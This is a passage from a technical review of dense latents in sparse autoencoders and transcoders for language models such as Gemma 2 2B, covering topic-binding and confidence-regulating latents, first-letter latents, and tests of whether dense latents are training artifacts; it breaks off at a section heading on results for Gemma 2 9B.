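Some dense latents in the middle layers stay active over long runs of consecutive tokens, and position doesn't explain when they start and stop. In an opposite pair, one latent often stops firing and the other starts when the text changes subject. The subject each latent fires on varies from text to text. In one article, latent 7541 in layer 12 fired on facts about a casino, while latent 2009, the other member of its pair, fired on the search for a buyer. In another article, 7541 fired on healthcare and 2009 on a press conference.

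Sun and colleagues call these context-binding latents. They suggest that such a pair works like a register in a computer, which holds different contents at different times. On this account, the two latents distinguish between whatever ideas are prominent in the current text, and neither has a fixed meaning.

They tested the effect of these directions by steering, which means changing the residual stream while the model writes:

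1. They gave Gemma 2 2B at least 400 tokens of a web text, ending at a line break, and collected the phrases of five or more tokens on which each latent in a pair had fired.
2. They let the model continue the text without interference. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether the continuation was more like the first latent's phrases, more like the second's, or unclear.
3. They had the model continue the text again, once steered towards each latent. To do this, they removed the space spanned by the pair from the stream and added one latent's direction, at twice the strength it had reached in that text.
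4. They counted how often steering flipped the judge's verdict, and what share of the flips went in the intended direction.

Counting flips matters because the unsteered continuation may already favour one of the latents. If steering only made the text more random, about half of the flips would go the right way. Sun and colleagues set their cut-off for a context-binding latent at 75% correct flips. One layer-13 pair reached 81.5% and one layer-12 pair reached 76.5%. Their plot included only pairs with at least 40 flips. Chance would produce 30 or more correct flips out of 40 about one time in a thousand, so it can't easily explain several such pairs.

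The direction of the flips shows that these pairs affect what the model writes about. To find out whether a pair's meaning depends on the text, Sun and colleagues repeated the judging with example phrases from other texts. For the 11 highest-scoring pairs, in layers 12 to 17, the judge found 53% to 80% of cases unclear with these examples, compared with 2% to 5% with examples from the same text.

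A language model's descriptions of the latents followed the same pattern. Its descriptions of latent 7541 were specific when it was given five examples from one text, such as references to a particular series of books, but vague when the five examples came from different texts, such as a state of being in control or advancing. Sun and colleagues point out that this would happen to some extent with any latent, because a description based on one text tends to include details of that text.

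They also acknowledge a rival reading, in which each latent has one general meaning too abstract to recognise easily. Latent 7541 might represent background information and latent 2009 an event in progress, which would fit both the casino article and the healthcare article. Such labels are easy to invent afterwards, but the steering results don't rule this reading out. Strengthening "background information" while the model is writing about a casino would make it produce facts about the casino, which would resemble the phrases on which the latent fired earlier.

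The rise in unclear verdicts is also inconclusive. A judge may well answer "unclear" when asked whether a passage about healthcare resembles phrases about a casino or phrases about a corporate sale, even if the passage and one set of phrases share an abstract property. Running the same comparison on sparse latents with a known general meaning would show how much of a rise to expect even when such a meaning exists.

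A more direct test would put the same two subjects into many texts while varying their order and roles. If the latents act as registers, either latent should be able to represent either subject. If the latents have fixed abstract meanings, each should represent whichever subject fits its meaning in a given text.

The workshop paper *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* had also found frequent latents that fire continuously on large blocks of text. A later experiment on layer 12 gives further reason to connect the dense part of the stream with topic. In *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, Deng, Jin and colleagues let a 24-dimensional component absorb part of the stream before a sparse dictionary reconstructed the rest. Removing the absorbed part reduced the accuracy of classifying exam questions by topic from 98.7% to chance, while removing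 2,048 sparse latents aligned with topics hardly changed it.

A classifier that works across many questions needs a signal that means the same thing in each. Deng and colleagues' result therefore suggests that the dense part of layer 12 contains some topic information in a fixed form, which is closer to the rival reading. The result is not conclusive, because 24 dimensions could hold both a fixed code for topic and a few registers. The removal also multiplied the model's prediction loss by 7.5, so it disrupted much more than topic.

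### Directions that the unembedding nearly ignores

The unembedding doesn't treat all directions in the final residual stream alike. A singular value decomposition, W = UΣVᵀ, finds a set of perpendicular directions in the stream and gives each one a singular value, which is the factor by which the matrix stretches it. A change along a direction with a singular value near zero hardly affects any token's score. Such directions make up a quasi-nullspace. (A true null space contains only directions with no effect at all.)

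Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found that the singular values of GPT-2 small's unembedding matrix drop sharply to near zero at about the 755th of 768. So about a dozen directions have almost no direct effect on the output. Yet some neurons in the last layer write almost exclusively along these directions, and those neurons have unusually large weights. Training penalises large weights, so it was unlikely to keep them unless they were useful.

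These neurons act through normalisation. Before the unembedding, the model divides the stream by a measure of its overall size. A large vector in the quasi-nullspace makes the stream longer without changing the scores directly, and the division then shrinks everything else. If the rest of the stream has length r and the added vector has length n, the scores shrink by a factor of

r / √(r² + n²)

which is one half when n is about 1.7 times r. Suppose that only two tokens are plausible and that their scores are 4 and 2. The final step of the model turns these into probabilities of 88% and 12%. After the scores are halved to 2 and 1, the probabilities are 73% and 27%. The order is the same, but the prediction is less confident. Its entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread over tokens, has gone up.

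Stolfo and colleagues tested this by setting a neuron to its average value, once with the normalisation factor free to change and once with it frozen at its original value. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, freezing made no significant difference to the effect on the model's loss. For six of these entropy neurons the difference was substantial, and in some cases only a small fraction of the effect remained. Similar neurons exist in several other model families, including Gemma and Llama 2. On repeated text, where a model can become overconfident that the repetition will continue, entropy neurons raised the entropy of its predictions, which limits the loss when the model is wrong.

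Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) provide a separate check in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They replaced the normalisation in GPT-2 models with a fixed linear operation, then trained the models a little further to recover performance. The neurons that regulate confidence became inactive, as we would expect if they work through normalisation. On a filtered test set, the modified models' average loss was at most about 0.1 higher than that of the best comparison model. Either this way of regulating confidence contributes little to average performance, or the models learned a substitute during the extra training.

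In *Context Copying Modulation* (2025), removing entropy neurons, which affect a model's confidence, changed whether the model relied on its prompt or on knowledge from training. Removing random neurons did so less often.

### Nullspace latents at layer 25

The quasi-nullspace contains a substantial part of the stream's length, so a dictionary has a strong incentive to reconstruct it. Stolfo and colleagues had already linked dense latents to this part of the unembedding in their workshop paper on opposite pairs. Sun and colleagues then looked for such latents at layer 25, the last layer of Gemma 2 2B. For each latent, they measured how much of its encoder vector e lies in the space spanned by the ten directions u₁ to u₁₀ with the smallest singular values:

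α = √((u₁·e)² + (u₂·e)² + … + (u₁₀·e)²) / ‖e‖

This is the length of the encoder vector's projection onto the space, divided by the vector's length. The formula in their paper omits the squares and the square root, but they describe the measure as a fraction of the norm, and the 2024 study of neurons used the norm.

About 65 of the 16,384 latents (0.4%) had an α above 0.2. Sun and colleagues call these nullspace-aligned. Three quarters of them were dense, and they made up 40% of the dense latents at that layer. The cut-off of 0.2 is well above chance, since a random vector in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would have an α of about 0.07. But it is still fairly generous, because a latent at the cut-off has 96% of its squared length outside the ten directions.

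It is hard to tell what these latents do from the text they fire on or from the tokens they promote, since many of those tokens are strings the model rarely saw in training. Sun and colleagues therefore measured the latents' effect on the entropy of the model's predictions. They took the latents with an α above 0.3, kept one from each opposite pair, and set the residual stream's value along each remaining latent's decoder vector to a constant. Some of these changes shifted the entropy much more than the same change did for 50 random latents.

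Latent 14325 had by far the largest effect. Removing the signal it shares with its partner, 13748, lowered the entropy of the model's output, which fits the explanation above that a shorter stream leads to larger scores and a more confident prediction. Freezing the normalisation factor made the effect much smaller. The combined value of the two latents also correlated strongly with the output entropy.

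This is some of the best evidence that a particular dense latent matches a signal with a function. But the frozen-normalisation test mainly confirms that the effect passes through normalisation. A direction that the unembedding maps almost to zero has no other way to affect the output after the last layer, so it would have been surprising if the effect had remained with normalisation frozen. The correlation with entropy and the neurons that perform the same task in other models are stronger reasons to think that the model regulates its confidence along this direction.

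The evidence also applies to only some of the nullspace-aligned latents, since others had almost no effect on entropy. Sun and colleagues speculate that these others may track attention sinks, the role that the first token seems to play in GPT-2 small. They base this on *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, in which Cancedda (2024) studied the 5% of directions that the unembedding of Llama 2 models amplifies least.

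In the 13-billion-parameter model, an early MLP writes a vector with a very large norm into the first token's stream, almost entirely within these directions. Removing the directions from the first token alone badly damaged predictions. When Cancedda instead swapped the contents of these directions between texts, which left the first token unchanged, predictions did not suffer as sharply. He concluded that this part of the stream mainly serves to make attention sinks possible.

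That explanation doesn't fit latents at layer 25 well, because no attention head reads the stream after the last layer. Cancedda also found that Llama 2 13B erases the long vector in its last few layers, and the Gemma 2 dictionaries weren't trained on the start-of-sequence token. The latents could still reflect leftovers on other tokens. Some later tokens that receive a lot of attention also have unusually large components in these directions, though Cancedda could not establish that these tokens serve as extra sinks.

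### Next tokens that share a first letter

Alphabet latents raise or lower the scores of many tokens that begin with the same letter. To find them, Sun and colleagues multiplied each latent's decoder vector by the unembedding, which gives the latent's direct effect on every token's score. They classified a latent as an alphabet latent if at least 90 of the 100 tokens whose scores it raised most, or at least 90 of the 100 whose scores it lowered most, started with the same character, ignoring spaces.

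At layer 25, 114 latents qualified. Of these, 21 were dense, a fifth of the layer's dense latents. These latents track the first letter of the next token, whereas earlier work had found latents for the first letter of the current token.

| Latent | Tokens affected | Density | Share of the top 100 with that first letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | T | 16% | 99% |
| 15287 | R | 16% | 98% |
| 13531 | M | 15% | 97% |
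| 2651 | U | 11% | 93% |
| 357 | B, mostly BR | 0.6% | 91% |
| 12114 | S, mostly SL | 0.6% | 95% |

A single letter can have several latents. The broad ones affect short tokens that share only the first letter, while the rarer ones affect longer tokens that share two or three. Sun and colleagues attribute this to feature splitting, in which a dictionary divides a broad latent into more specific ones. The rarer latents could reflect common letter combinations.

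This test determines the latent's effect from the weights, without an experiment. Only normalisation and the unembedding follow the last layer, so adding the decoder vector for "R" must raise the scores of those tokens relative to others. An experiment would still be useful for measuring how much the latents matter on ordinary text.

It is less clear when these latents fire. English words begin with T far more often than with U, yet the T latent fires on 16% of tokens and the U latent on 11%. If the U latent fired only when the next token was likely to begin with U, it would fire much less often. It may fire whenever such tokens become slightly more likely than usual, or its activations may be very noisy. One could check by comparing its activation with the total probability the model assigns to tokens beginning with U.

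These latents are dense only at the final layer, which makes sense because that layer's output has to determine scores for specific tokens, while earlier layers have to represent the meaning and grammar of what might come next. The groups of tokens also include odd short strings such as "rb" and "getR", which suggests that the direction reflects how the unembedding arranges its vocabulary as well as the model's predictions.

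### Changes from layer to layer

Sun and colleagues counted the latents with densities above 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% at each of the model's 26 layers. They also compared the dense subspaces of different layers, using only latents with a density above 20%, and took the median principal angle for each comparison. Principal angles are found by taking the two directions, one in each subspace, that are closest together, then the next closest two at right angles to those, and so on. An angle of 0° means that the subspaces share a direction, and 90° means that the two directions do not overlap.

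| Layers | Number of dense latents | Typical kinds | Dense subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Jumps at some layers, but only at the 5% and 10% cut-offs | Word class, position in the sentence and paragraph | Similar across these layers |
| 5–23 | Almost constant at every cut-off | Topic, position in the context | Changes at first, then similar across layers 10–22 |
| 24–25 | Rises | Confidence, first letter of the next token | Very different from earlier layers |

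The jumps in the early layers come largely from latents related to parts of speech. Because the jumps don't appear at the 20% and 30% cut-offs, Sun and colleagues attribute them to variation in dictionary training rather than real differences between layers. That makes the meaningful-word latents look less robust than the others. Word class may be present in the stream at all of these layers, with the dictionaries representing it sometimes with a few latents just above the 10% cut-off and sometimes with more latents just below it.

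The stability of the middle layers is expected, because a signal written at layer 10 can stay in the residual stream and produce a dense latent in each of the next dozen dictionaries. The dense latents in those layers are therefore not independent findings.

As a control, Sun and colleagues compared the spaces spanned by 100 randomly chosen non-dense latents from each layer and found median angles near 90°. This shows that the method alone doesn't produce the similarity between dense subspaces. But it doesn't show that dense signals persist longer than sparse ones, because even if two dictionaries contained the same 16,384 latents, two random samples of 100 would on average have fewer than one in common. A fairer comparison would match each sparse latent with the most similar latent in the other layer.

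### The densest latents in a cross-layer transcoder

In research notes from April 2025, Brian Chen and Josh Batson of Anthropic reported some similar latents in a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million latents, which the company had trained to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. A transcoder imitates a step of the model's computation by predicting an MLP's output from its input, whereas an SAE reconstructs the vector it reads. In the cross-layer version, latents that read from one layer can also contribute to the MLP outputs of later layers (*CLT-Forge*, 2026).

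Anthropic's team had often assumed that latents active on a large share of tokens were noise. Chen and Batson examined the ten densest and found plausible interpretations for six. Many of these were low-level signals about tokenisation or grammar. The densest fired on content words. Others fired on newlines, commas, places where a sentence or clause could end, and places where a sentence was unlikely to end.

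The latent for content words closely resembles the meaningful-word latents in Gemma 2, which makes it more likely that language models generally have such a signal. Latents this broad remained even though a dictionary with 30 million latents could have divided "content words" into thousands of narrower groups. Chen and Batson therefore suspected that all ten have an interpretable role, including the four they couldn't explain. Those four might also span part of a meaningful subspace without lining up with its natural directions.

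These informal notes cover ten latents, and the interpretations rest on the researchers' judgement. Chen and Batson saw no clear counterparts to these latents among the dense latents in the workshop paper, except for the content-word latent. This isn't surprising, because the model and method were different, and a transcoder doesn't need to represent information that only passes through the residual stream.

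The dense latents in the transcoder didn't form opposite pairs either. Chen and Batson joined each latent's decoder vectors for all layers into one vector and compared these. The latents for content words, newlines and commas had pairwise cosine similarities of about 0.5. The latents for likely and unlikely places to end a sentence had the most nearly opposite meanings, but their similarity was only −0.14, whereas that of an opposite pair in an SAE would be close to −1.

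The difference probably comes from what each method has to represent. An opposite pair in an SAE reconstructs a single line in activation space, whereas a transcoder latent represents an operation that detects one pattern and writes another. If an MLP does something when a sentence could end, there is no reason to expect it to do the exact reverse when the sentence couldn't.

MLP neurons show how a transcoder can lack such pairs even when it writes in both directions along a line. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found that many frequently active latents closely matched a single MLP neuron. On average, these latents fired over ten times as often as the rest, and in late layers they accounted for around half of all activations or more.

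In these models, a neuron multiplies two readings of its input, one along a gate direction g and one along a second direction u. It is strongly active only when the gate reading is large and positive, but the second reading can have either sign. The neuron therefore writes its output vector when the input matches g + u and the negative of that vector when the input matches g − u. A transcoder often uses a separate latent for each case. The two latents have opposite decoder vectors, but their encoder vectors are nearly at right angles, as g + u and g − u are when g and u have equal length. Such a pair would therefore have an antipodality score close to zero.

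This can't be the whole explanation for Anthropic's result. Chen and Batson compared decoder vectors, and the two latents for one neuron should have opposite decoder vectors, although the partner of a very dense latent might fire too rarely to be among the ten. The latents for content words, newlines and commas also belong to early layers, where Shabalin and Piotrowski found few latents that match neurons, so the more general point about operations explains these three better.

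## Tests of whether dense latents are training artifacts

The claim that dense latents are real can mean three different things, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| The residual stream contains a subspace that dictionaries cover with dense latents | Removing the subspace and retraining; comparing subspaces across random seeds |
| Each dense latent matches one of the model's own features | Comparing individual latents across seeds and sparsity settings |
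| The model uses the signals | Changing a signal and measuring the effect on the output |

A dense subspace can exist even if no latent in it matches a feature, and the residual stream can contain a signal that doesn't affect any prediction. The steering and entropy experiments on Gemma 2 2B tested whether signals affect predictions, but only for some of the topic and confidence latents.

### Removing the dense subspace

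Sun and colleagues tested for a dense subspace by deleting it from the data. They worked with the residual stream at layer 25, the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, and trained TopK dictionaries on 1 billion tokens of web text. They did this with 16,384 latents and again with 32,768. For each size:

1. They trained a dictionary on the ordinary activations and found its dense latents by measuring densities on 100 million tokens from another collection of web text.
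2. They removed the space that those dense latents span from every activation vector, and trained a new dictionary on what was left.
3. As a control, they picked an equal number of non-dense latents from the original dictionary, removed the space that those span instead, and trained another dictionary.

If the columns of a matrix Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the removed space, the new dictionary sees

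x′ = x − QQᵀx

in place of x, and nothing in its training data varies along the removed directions.

At both sizes, the dictionary trained without the dense subspace had far fewer dense latents than the original or the control. Sun and colleagues report "virtually no" dense latents in their introduction but "much fewer" in their results, while the workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, reports that no new ones appeared. The density plot, which Sun and colleagues caption as a reduction, supports "much fewer".

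This is good evidence against one kind of artifact, in which the training procedure produces dense latents whatever the data. If that were happening, the new dictionary should have learned new dense latents in the remaining dimensions. Nanda's cluster of rare latents did re-form in this way when he ruled out its original direction.

The use of TopK makes the result a little stronger. The densities in a TopK dictionary always add up to k, so other latents had to take the places that the dense latents had occupied on each token. Those latents could have become dense, but few did. The control almost certainly removed at least as many dimensions, so the result isn't just a consequence of having fewer dimensions to reconstruct.

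### Variance as a rival explanation

The result doesn't show that the removed directions were features, because removing the directions with the most variance would reduce the number of dense latents either way. By the earlier derivation, a pair of latents along a direction becomes dense once the variance along it is large enough relative to the penalty for firing, whatever the variation consists of.

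This test could mislead in the earlier example, where a pair of dense latents along a direction d stands in for 1,000 sparse features. If a researcher deletes d and retrains the autoencoder, the pair can't come back, which would seem to confirm a dense feature that never existed.

The control doesn't address this, because Sun and colleagues matched it to the dense latents by number, not by variance. If a dense latent fires on 30% of tokens and a non-dense one on 0.5%, with similar values when active, the dense latent contributes 60 times as much to the average squared length of the reconstruction. Removing a hundred non-dense directions would leave most of the stream's variance in place, so it is unsurprising that the control dictionary still had its dense latents.

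It is unclear how much variance the dense subspace contains at layer 25. Stolfo and colleagues first reported an alignment with the principal directions that would make the variance explanation very plausible, but the fuller study found much less alignment. Even so, a direction outside the top five principal components can still have much more variance than most of the stream's 2,304 dimensions.

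A fairer control would remove the same number of dimensions, chosen only for their variance. The natural choice is the largest principal components, since no other set of the same size contains more variance. There are two possible outcomes:

- If the dense latents vanish again, the original result shows only that dense latents need directions with a lot of variance.
- If many survive, their density depends on something else, such as a signal of modest size that is present on most tokens.

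Even this control would not show whether the dense signals carry information. To test that, one could swap each token's component in the dense subspace with that of another token chosen at random. This would preserve the variation within the subspace but remove its relation to the text. By the derivation, a dictionary retrained on the altered activations should learn dense latents again. If it did, their appearance would be evidence only of variation in the subspace.

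The experiment also covers only the last layer, whose dense subspace is very different from those of earlier layers. The result may well extend to the position latents of early layers and the topic latents of middle layers, but that is a guess. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication at another layer or in another model in 2026.

### The number of dense latents during training

Sun and colleagues also counted the dense latents during training. In every configuration of the removal experiment, the count levelled off within about the first 100,000 steps and stayed stable. They conclude that dense latents are not noise from late in optimisation.

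The early plateau distinguishes dense latents from the ultralow-density cluster of 2023, where longer training turned more of the latents off. It also makes too little training a less likely explanation for dense latents. But if the loss itself rewards an artifact, the artifact should also appear early and stay, so an early plateau is consistent with either an artifact of this kind or a real feature.

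Dictionaries generally do most of their learning early in training. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tracked a JumpReLU dictionary through training. After 5% of the steps, it explained 80% of the variance in the activations, compared with 86% at the end. Yet most of its decoder vectors still pointed close to their random initial directions. A latent that settles early has therefore not necessarily found a feature.

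### Stability across random seeds

In the workshop paper on high-frequency latents, the subspace spanned by these latents recurred across random seeds, but the individual latents did not. This is evidence that a dense subspace exists, but also evidence against treating each dense latent as one of the model's own units.

Different sets of dense latents can work almost equally well because dense latents are often active together. If two latents have perpendicular decoder vectors and both fire on nearly every token, rotating both vectors within their plane, and the encoder vectors with them, gives almost the same reconstruction with the same number of active latents. If the two latents were rare and fired on different tokens, the same rotation would make both necessary where one had been enough, and the sparsity pressure would push the vectors back. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) makes the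 more general point that the only exact symmetries of an SAE are reordering its latents and rescaling them by positive factors, but that approximate symmetries can remain within a group of latents that fire together.

However, the recurrence of the subspace has the same weakness as the removal experiment. Any dictionary that reconstructs the residual stream well has to cover the directions with the most variance, so we would expect the subspace to recur even if it contained no dense features.

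Frequent latents are not always unstable. Gao and colleagues repeatedly found the same few dense latents in GPT-2 small, including the pair that tracks position. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained nine TopK dictionaries on the output of one MLP in Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order. They counted a latent as shared between two dictionaries if it had a partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both the encoder and decoder vectors. Only 42% of latents were shared between a given pair of dictionaries, and only 30% were shared for a larger dictionary on Llama 3 8B.

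The latents that fired most often had counterparts in all the other dictionaries, and the rarest had none. Between these extremes, many latents without counterparts fired more often than those that had counterparts in every dictionary. One way to reconcile these findings is that a dense latent recurs when its signal clearly differs from the others in variance or shape, while the rest can rotate among themselves. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement across seeds also depends on the type of dictionary, with those trained with an L1 penalty agreeing more than TopK ones.

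According to Google DeepMind's interpretability team, every Gemma Scope dictionary started from the same random seed. Sun and colleagues identified their types of dense latent in Gemma 2 using these dictionaries, so the presence of the same types at many layers is little evidence of whether they would appear with a different seed.

### A subspace can recur without its latents

In the closest follow-up from 2026, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues studied the same pattern on a much larger scale. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries on layer 7 of GPT-2's residual stream, each with 16,384 latents and k = 64. For every latent in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a latent with a similar decoder vector. They called latents stable if they recurred in at least 95% of the dictionaries and unstable if they recurred in at most 5%.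 Relatively few latents fell between these thresholds.

The unstable latents occupied fewer effective dimensions than the stable ones (around 60% of the stream's dimensions, compared with 80%), and the space they occupied was similar from seed to seed. Gerasimov and colleagues then built synthetic data in which the true features lay in a low-dimensional space. The dictionaries recovered the space but not the individual features. Latents that fail to recur may therefore still span a space containing real features that the dictionary cannot single out.

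This study does not replicate the finding about dense latents, because its unstable latents fired rarely, on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. Masking unstable latents also damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than masking stable ones, even when four times as many were masked to allow for the difference in frequency. Dense latents probably matter more, since they reconstruct signals that are present on a large share of tokens. The study does show that a subspace can recur while its latents change even when the signals are not dense.

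Recurrence also doesn't guarantee that a latent is interpretable. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined dictionaries for a model that predicts the structure of proteins and other biological molecules. An early comparison of the most and least stable latents, matched for frequency, found no difference in interpretability, but the matching had placed both groups in a high-frequency band where almost no latent was clearly interpretable. Stability and interpretability are evidently separate properties, though results from a protein model may not carry over to language models.

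### Dictionaries with the wrong sparsity

The researcher's choice of L0 can also distort a dictionary. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that the correct L0 is the number of features actually active on an average token, and that a dictionary with the wrong L0 mixes features together.

They demonstrate this on synthetic data with known features. In their simplest example there are five features, each active on 40% of inputs, so an average input has two active features. One of the five tends to occur with each of the others. A dictionary with an L0 of 2 learned all five perfectly. Another, with an L0 of 1.8, started from the correct solution, but training moved it away. Its latents for the other four features each took on a share of the feature they tended to occur with. When the correlations were negative, the latents took on a negative share instead.

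Latents mix features because mixing improves the reconstruction when too few latents can be active. If two features often occur together and only one latent can be active for them, a latent that combines both gives a smaller average error. In a larger example with 50 features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso set L0 to about half its true value. The trained dictionary was incorrect, but its squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary containing exactly the true features.

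These experiments give evidence on both sides of whether dense latents are training artifacts. In the larger example, the features' frequencies ranged from 34.5% down to 5%, so about four fifths of the features were dense by the 10% cut-off. With the correct L0, the dictionary learned every feature, so dense features are not a problem for sparse autoencoders in principle. When L0 was too low, all the latents were degraded, especially those for the most frequent features.

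Many public dictionaries have an L0 below 100, which may well be too low. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated the correct L0 for several layers of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B by finding the value at which inactive latents overlap least with the activations. Their estimate was around 200, which is also where individual latents were best at identifying known concepts. If this estimate is right, the dense latents in dictionaries with a lower L0 are likely to be mixtures of features, and a position latent could partly represent other features that tend to occur late in a text.

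A whole dictionary may have no single correct L0. At an L0 of 750 in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, some latents seemed to have become cleaner while others had become more mixed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that this L0 was too high for some latents and too low for others. Dense and rare latents could easily differ in this way.

None of this suggests that a low L0 creates dense latents out of nothing. In the Gemma 2 9B counts, the sparsest dictionaries had almost no latents above 10% density, and in GPT-2 small the number of dense latents increased with k. A wrong L0 is therefore a reason to doubt that an individual dense latent matches a feature, but a much weaker reason to doubt that the dense subspace is real. Repeating the classification of dense latents in Gemma 2 with dictionaries at an L0 of about 200 would be a useful test of which types remain and whether they become cleaner.

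### Random directions as a baseline

Dictionaries that have hardly learned any directions can pass some of the usual tests of latents, so passing those tests is weaker evidence than it looks. Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. In one version, they started each decoder vector at a random direction and kept its cosine similarity with that direction at or above 0.8. In 2,304 dimensions, the chance that any of these vectors could reach a given feature's direction is less than one in 10³⁰⁰.

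| Measure | Fully trained | Decoder kept near random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 85% | 79% |
| Interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Accuracy of the single best latent for a concept | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Score for targeted edits to the model's output | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These figures are for BatchTopK at an L0 of 160. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that lets the number of active latents differ between tokens. Across several baselines, models and layers, the fully trained dictionaries explained significantly more variance than the baselines in all 30 comparisons. They were also significantly better at identifying concepts in 21 comparisons and at targeted edits in 20. Korznikov and colleagues describe their result as a criticism of the evaluations, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

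A plausible label for a dense latent is weak evidence on its own. With tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with any given property by chance. The evidence for the position and word-class latents in Gemma 2 is mostly correlations and example texts. Sun and colleagues searched only among dense latents, which are far fewer, so chance is less of a worry, but a direction needs only a moderate overlap with a position signal to correlate with position. Running the same tests on dictionaries with random decoder vectors would show how many "position latents" to expect when training can't find the right direction.

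A synthetic experiment by the same team is more favourable to dense latents. They generated data from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with frequencies from about 0.0003% to 6%, and trained four kinds of dictionary. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others recovered between 7% and 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. If this carries over to language models, frequent latents are more likely than rare ones to match real features. But the features in the experiment were independent of one another, and even the most frequent was below the 10% cut-off.

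### Dictionaries for untrained transformers

A different baseline trains the dictionary as usual but randomises the language model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK dictionaries on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size.

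The team scored each latent by having a language model describe when it fires, then testing whether the description picked out the right tokens in new text. For the larger models, latents from random transformers scored about as well as latents from trained ones. In a control where each token received a new random vector every time it occurred, scores were close to chance. So the method needs some consistent structure in its input, but the text and the architecture can supply it without any learning.

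In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens than those in earlier layers, as we would expect if they represent more abstract properties, while in random models most still responded to only one token or a few. No single token makes up 10% of ordinary text, so latents of that kind can't be dense. This suggests that random transformers may produce fewer dense latents, but Heap and colleagues averaged over samples of 100 latents, which would contain few dense ones anyway.

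Counting the dense latents in sparse autoencoders trained on untrained transformers would be a simple and informative experiment, and the result probably depends on the type of latent. Position can enter the residual stream of an untrained transformer through attention, so dense position latents might well appear. They would not be artifacts of the dictionary, because they would represent a real signal in the activations, but the model would not have learned to use that signal. Latents that regulate confidence or favour a first letter should be missing, because they depend on how trained layers write to the unembedding. Finding them anyway would be a serious problem for the present account of what they do.

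### The latents without an explanation

Sun and colleagues explain less than half of the dense latents in Gemma 2 2B, even though several of their tests have generous cut-offs. They don't claim that every dense latent is meaningful. Their list of types may also be incomplete. For example, the workshop paper mentions frequent latents that fire on numerical data, but the later study has no separate category for them.

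An unexplained latent may be a blend of several dense signals rather than an artifact. In that case, studying each latent's example texts more closely would not help much. It would be better to search the whole subspace for directions that track a known property, as one would with a probe, and measure how much of the subspace they account for.

Some dense latents may be noisy sums of sparse features. If so, they should weaken as the dictionary grows and learns those features separately. The evidence so far leans slightly against this explanation. Dense latents appeared at both dictionary sizes in the removal experiment, and the latents that follow the first principal component at layer 12 persisted when the dictionary size changed. Anthropic's transcoder, which has 30 million latents, still had some very dense ones.

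Even very large dictionaries miss many features, and doubling the size from 16,384 to 32,768 is a small step. A more sensitive test would subtract everything that a much larger dictionary's sparse latents reconstruct, then measure how much variance remains along each dense direction. If most of the variance disappears, the dense latent was reconstructing sparse features that the smaller dictionary missed. Otherwise, the case for a dense signal is much stronger.

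## Penalising dense latents, or giving dense signals their own place

People who train dictionaries have to handle dense latents before anyone has settled what these latents are. They can change the loss so that few dense latents form, or they can accept that some signals are dense and represent them in a separate part of the dictionary, which leaves the sparse latents free for everything else.

### A penalty on frequency

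Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried the first approach in a set of informal research notes from March 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues began with a property of the L0 penalty. Averaged over tokens, it equals

λ(p₁ + p₂ + … + p_M) = λ × M × (mean density)

so for a dictionary of a given size it depends only on the mean density. A few latents can fire almost constantly at no extra cost, provided that the others fire a little less. TopK has the same gap, because k also fixes only the average.

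The team's quadratic-frequency penalty adds a second term:

λ Σᵢ pᵢ(1 + pᵢ/p₀) = λ Σᵢ (pᵢ + pᵢ²/p₀)

p₀ is the density at which the two terms are equal. Far below p₀ the penalty is almost the same as the ordinary L0 penalty, and far above it the squared term dominates. Each density is estimated from the current batch of training tokens. Smith and colleagues tried p₀ values of 0.1 and 0.01 because they wanted to suppress latents that fire on more than about 10% of tokens.

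Under the L0 penalty, each additional firing adds λ to the loss, whichever latent fires. Under the new penalty it adds λ(1 + 2p/p₀). With p₀ = 0.1, that is 1.02λ for a latent that fires on one token in a thousand and 9λ for one that fires on 40% of tokens.

A simpler penalty would be the sum of the squared densities alone. Smith and colleagues decided against it because it hardly penalises rare latents. The densities of these latents would drift upwards, leaving the dictionary without very frequent or very rare latents.

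The squared term also makes it cheaper to divide a signal among several latents. Suppose a signal needs a latent on 40% of tokens, and several latents can share those tokens without overlapping. With p₀ = 0.1, the penalties are:

| Latents sharing the signal | Density of each | L0 penalty | Quadratic-frequency penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.4λ | 2.0λ |
| 2 | 20% | 0.4λ | 1.2λ |
| 8 | 5% | 0.4λ | 0.6λ |
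| 40 | 1% | 0.4λ | 0.44λ |

The eight latents reconstruct the same signal on the same tokens as the single latent, but their total penalty is less than a third as large. A dictionary can therefore keep the signal and still avoid most of the penalty.

### Results on Gemma 2 9B

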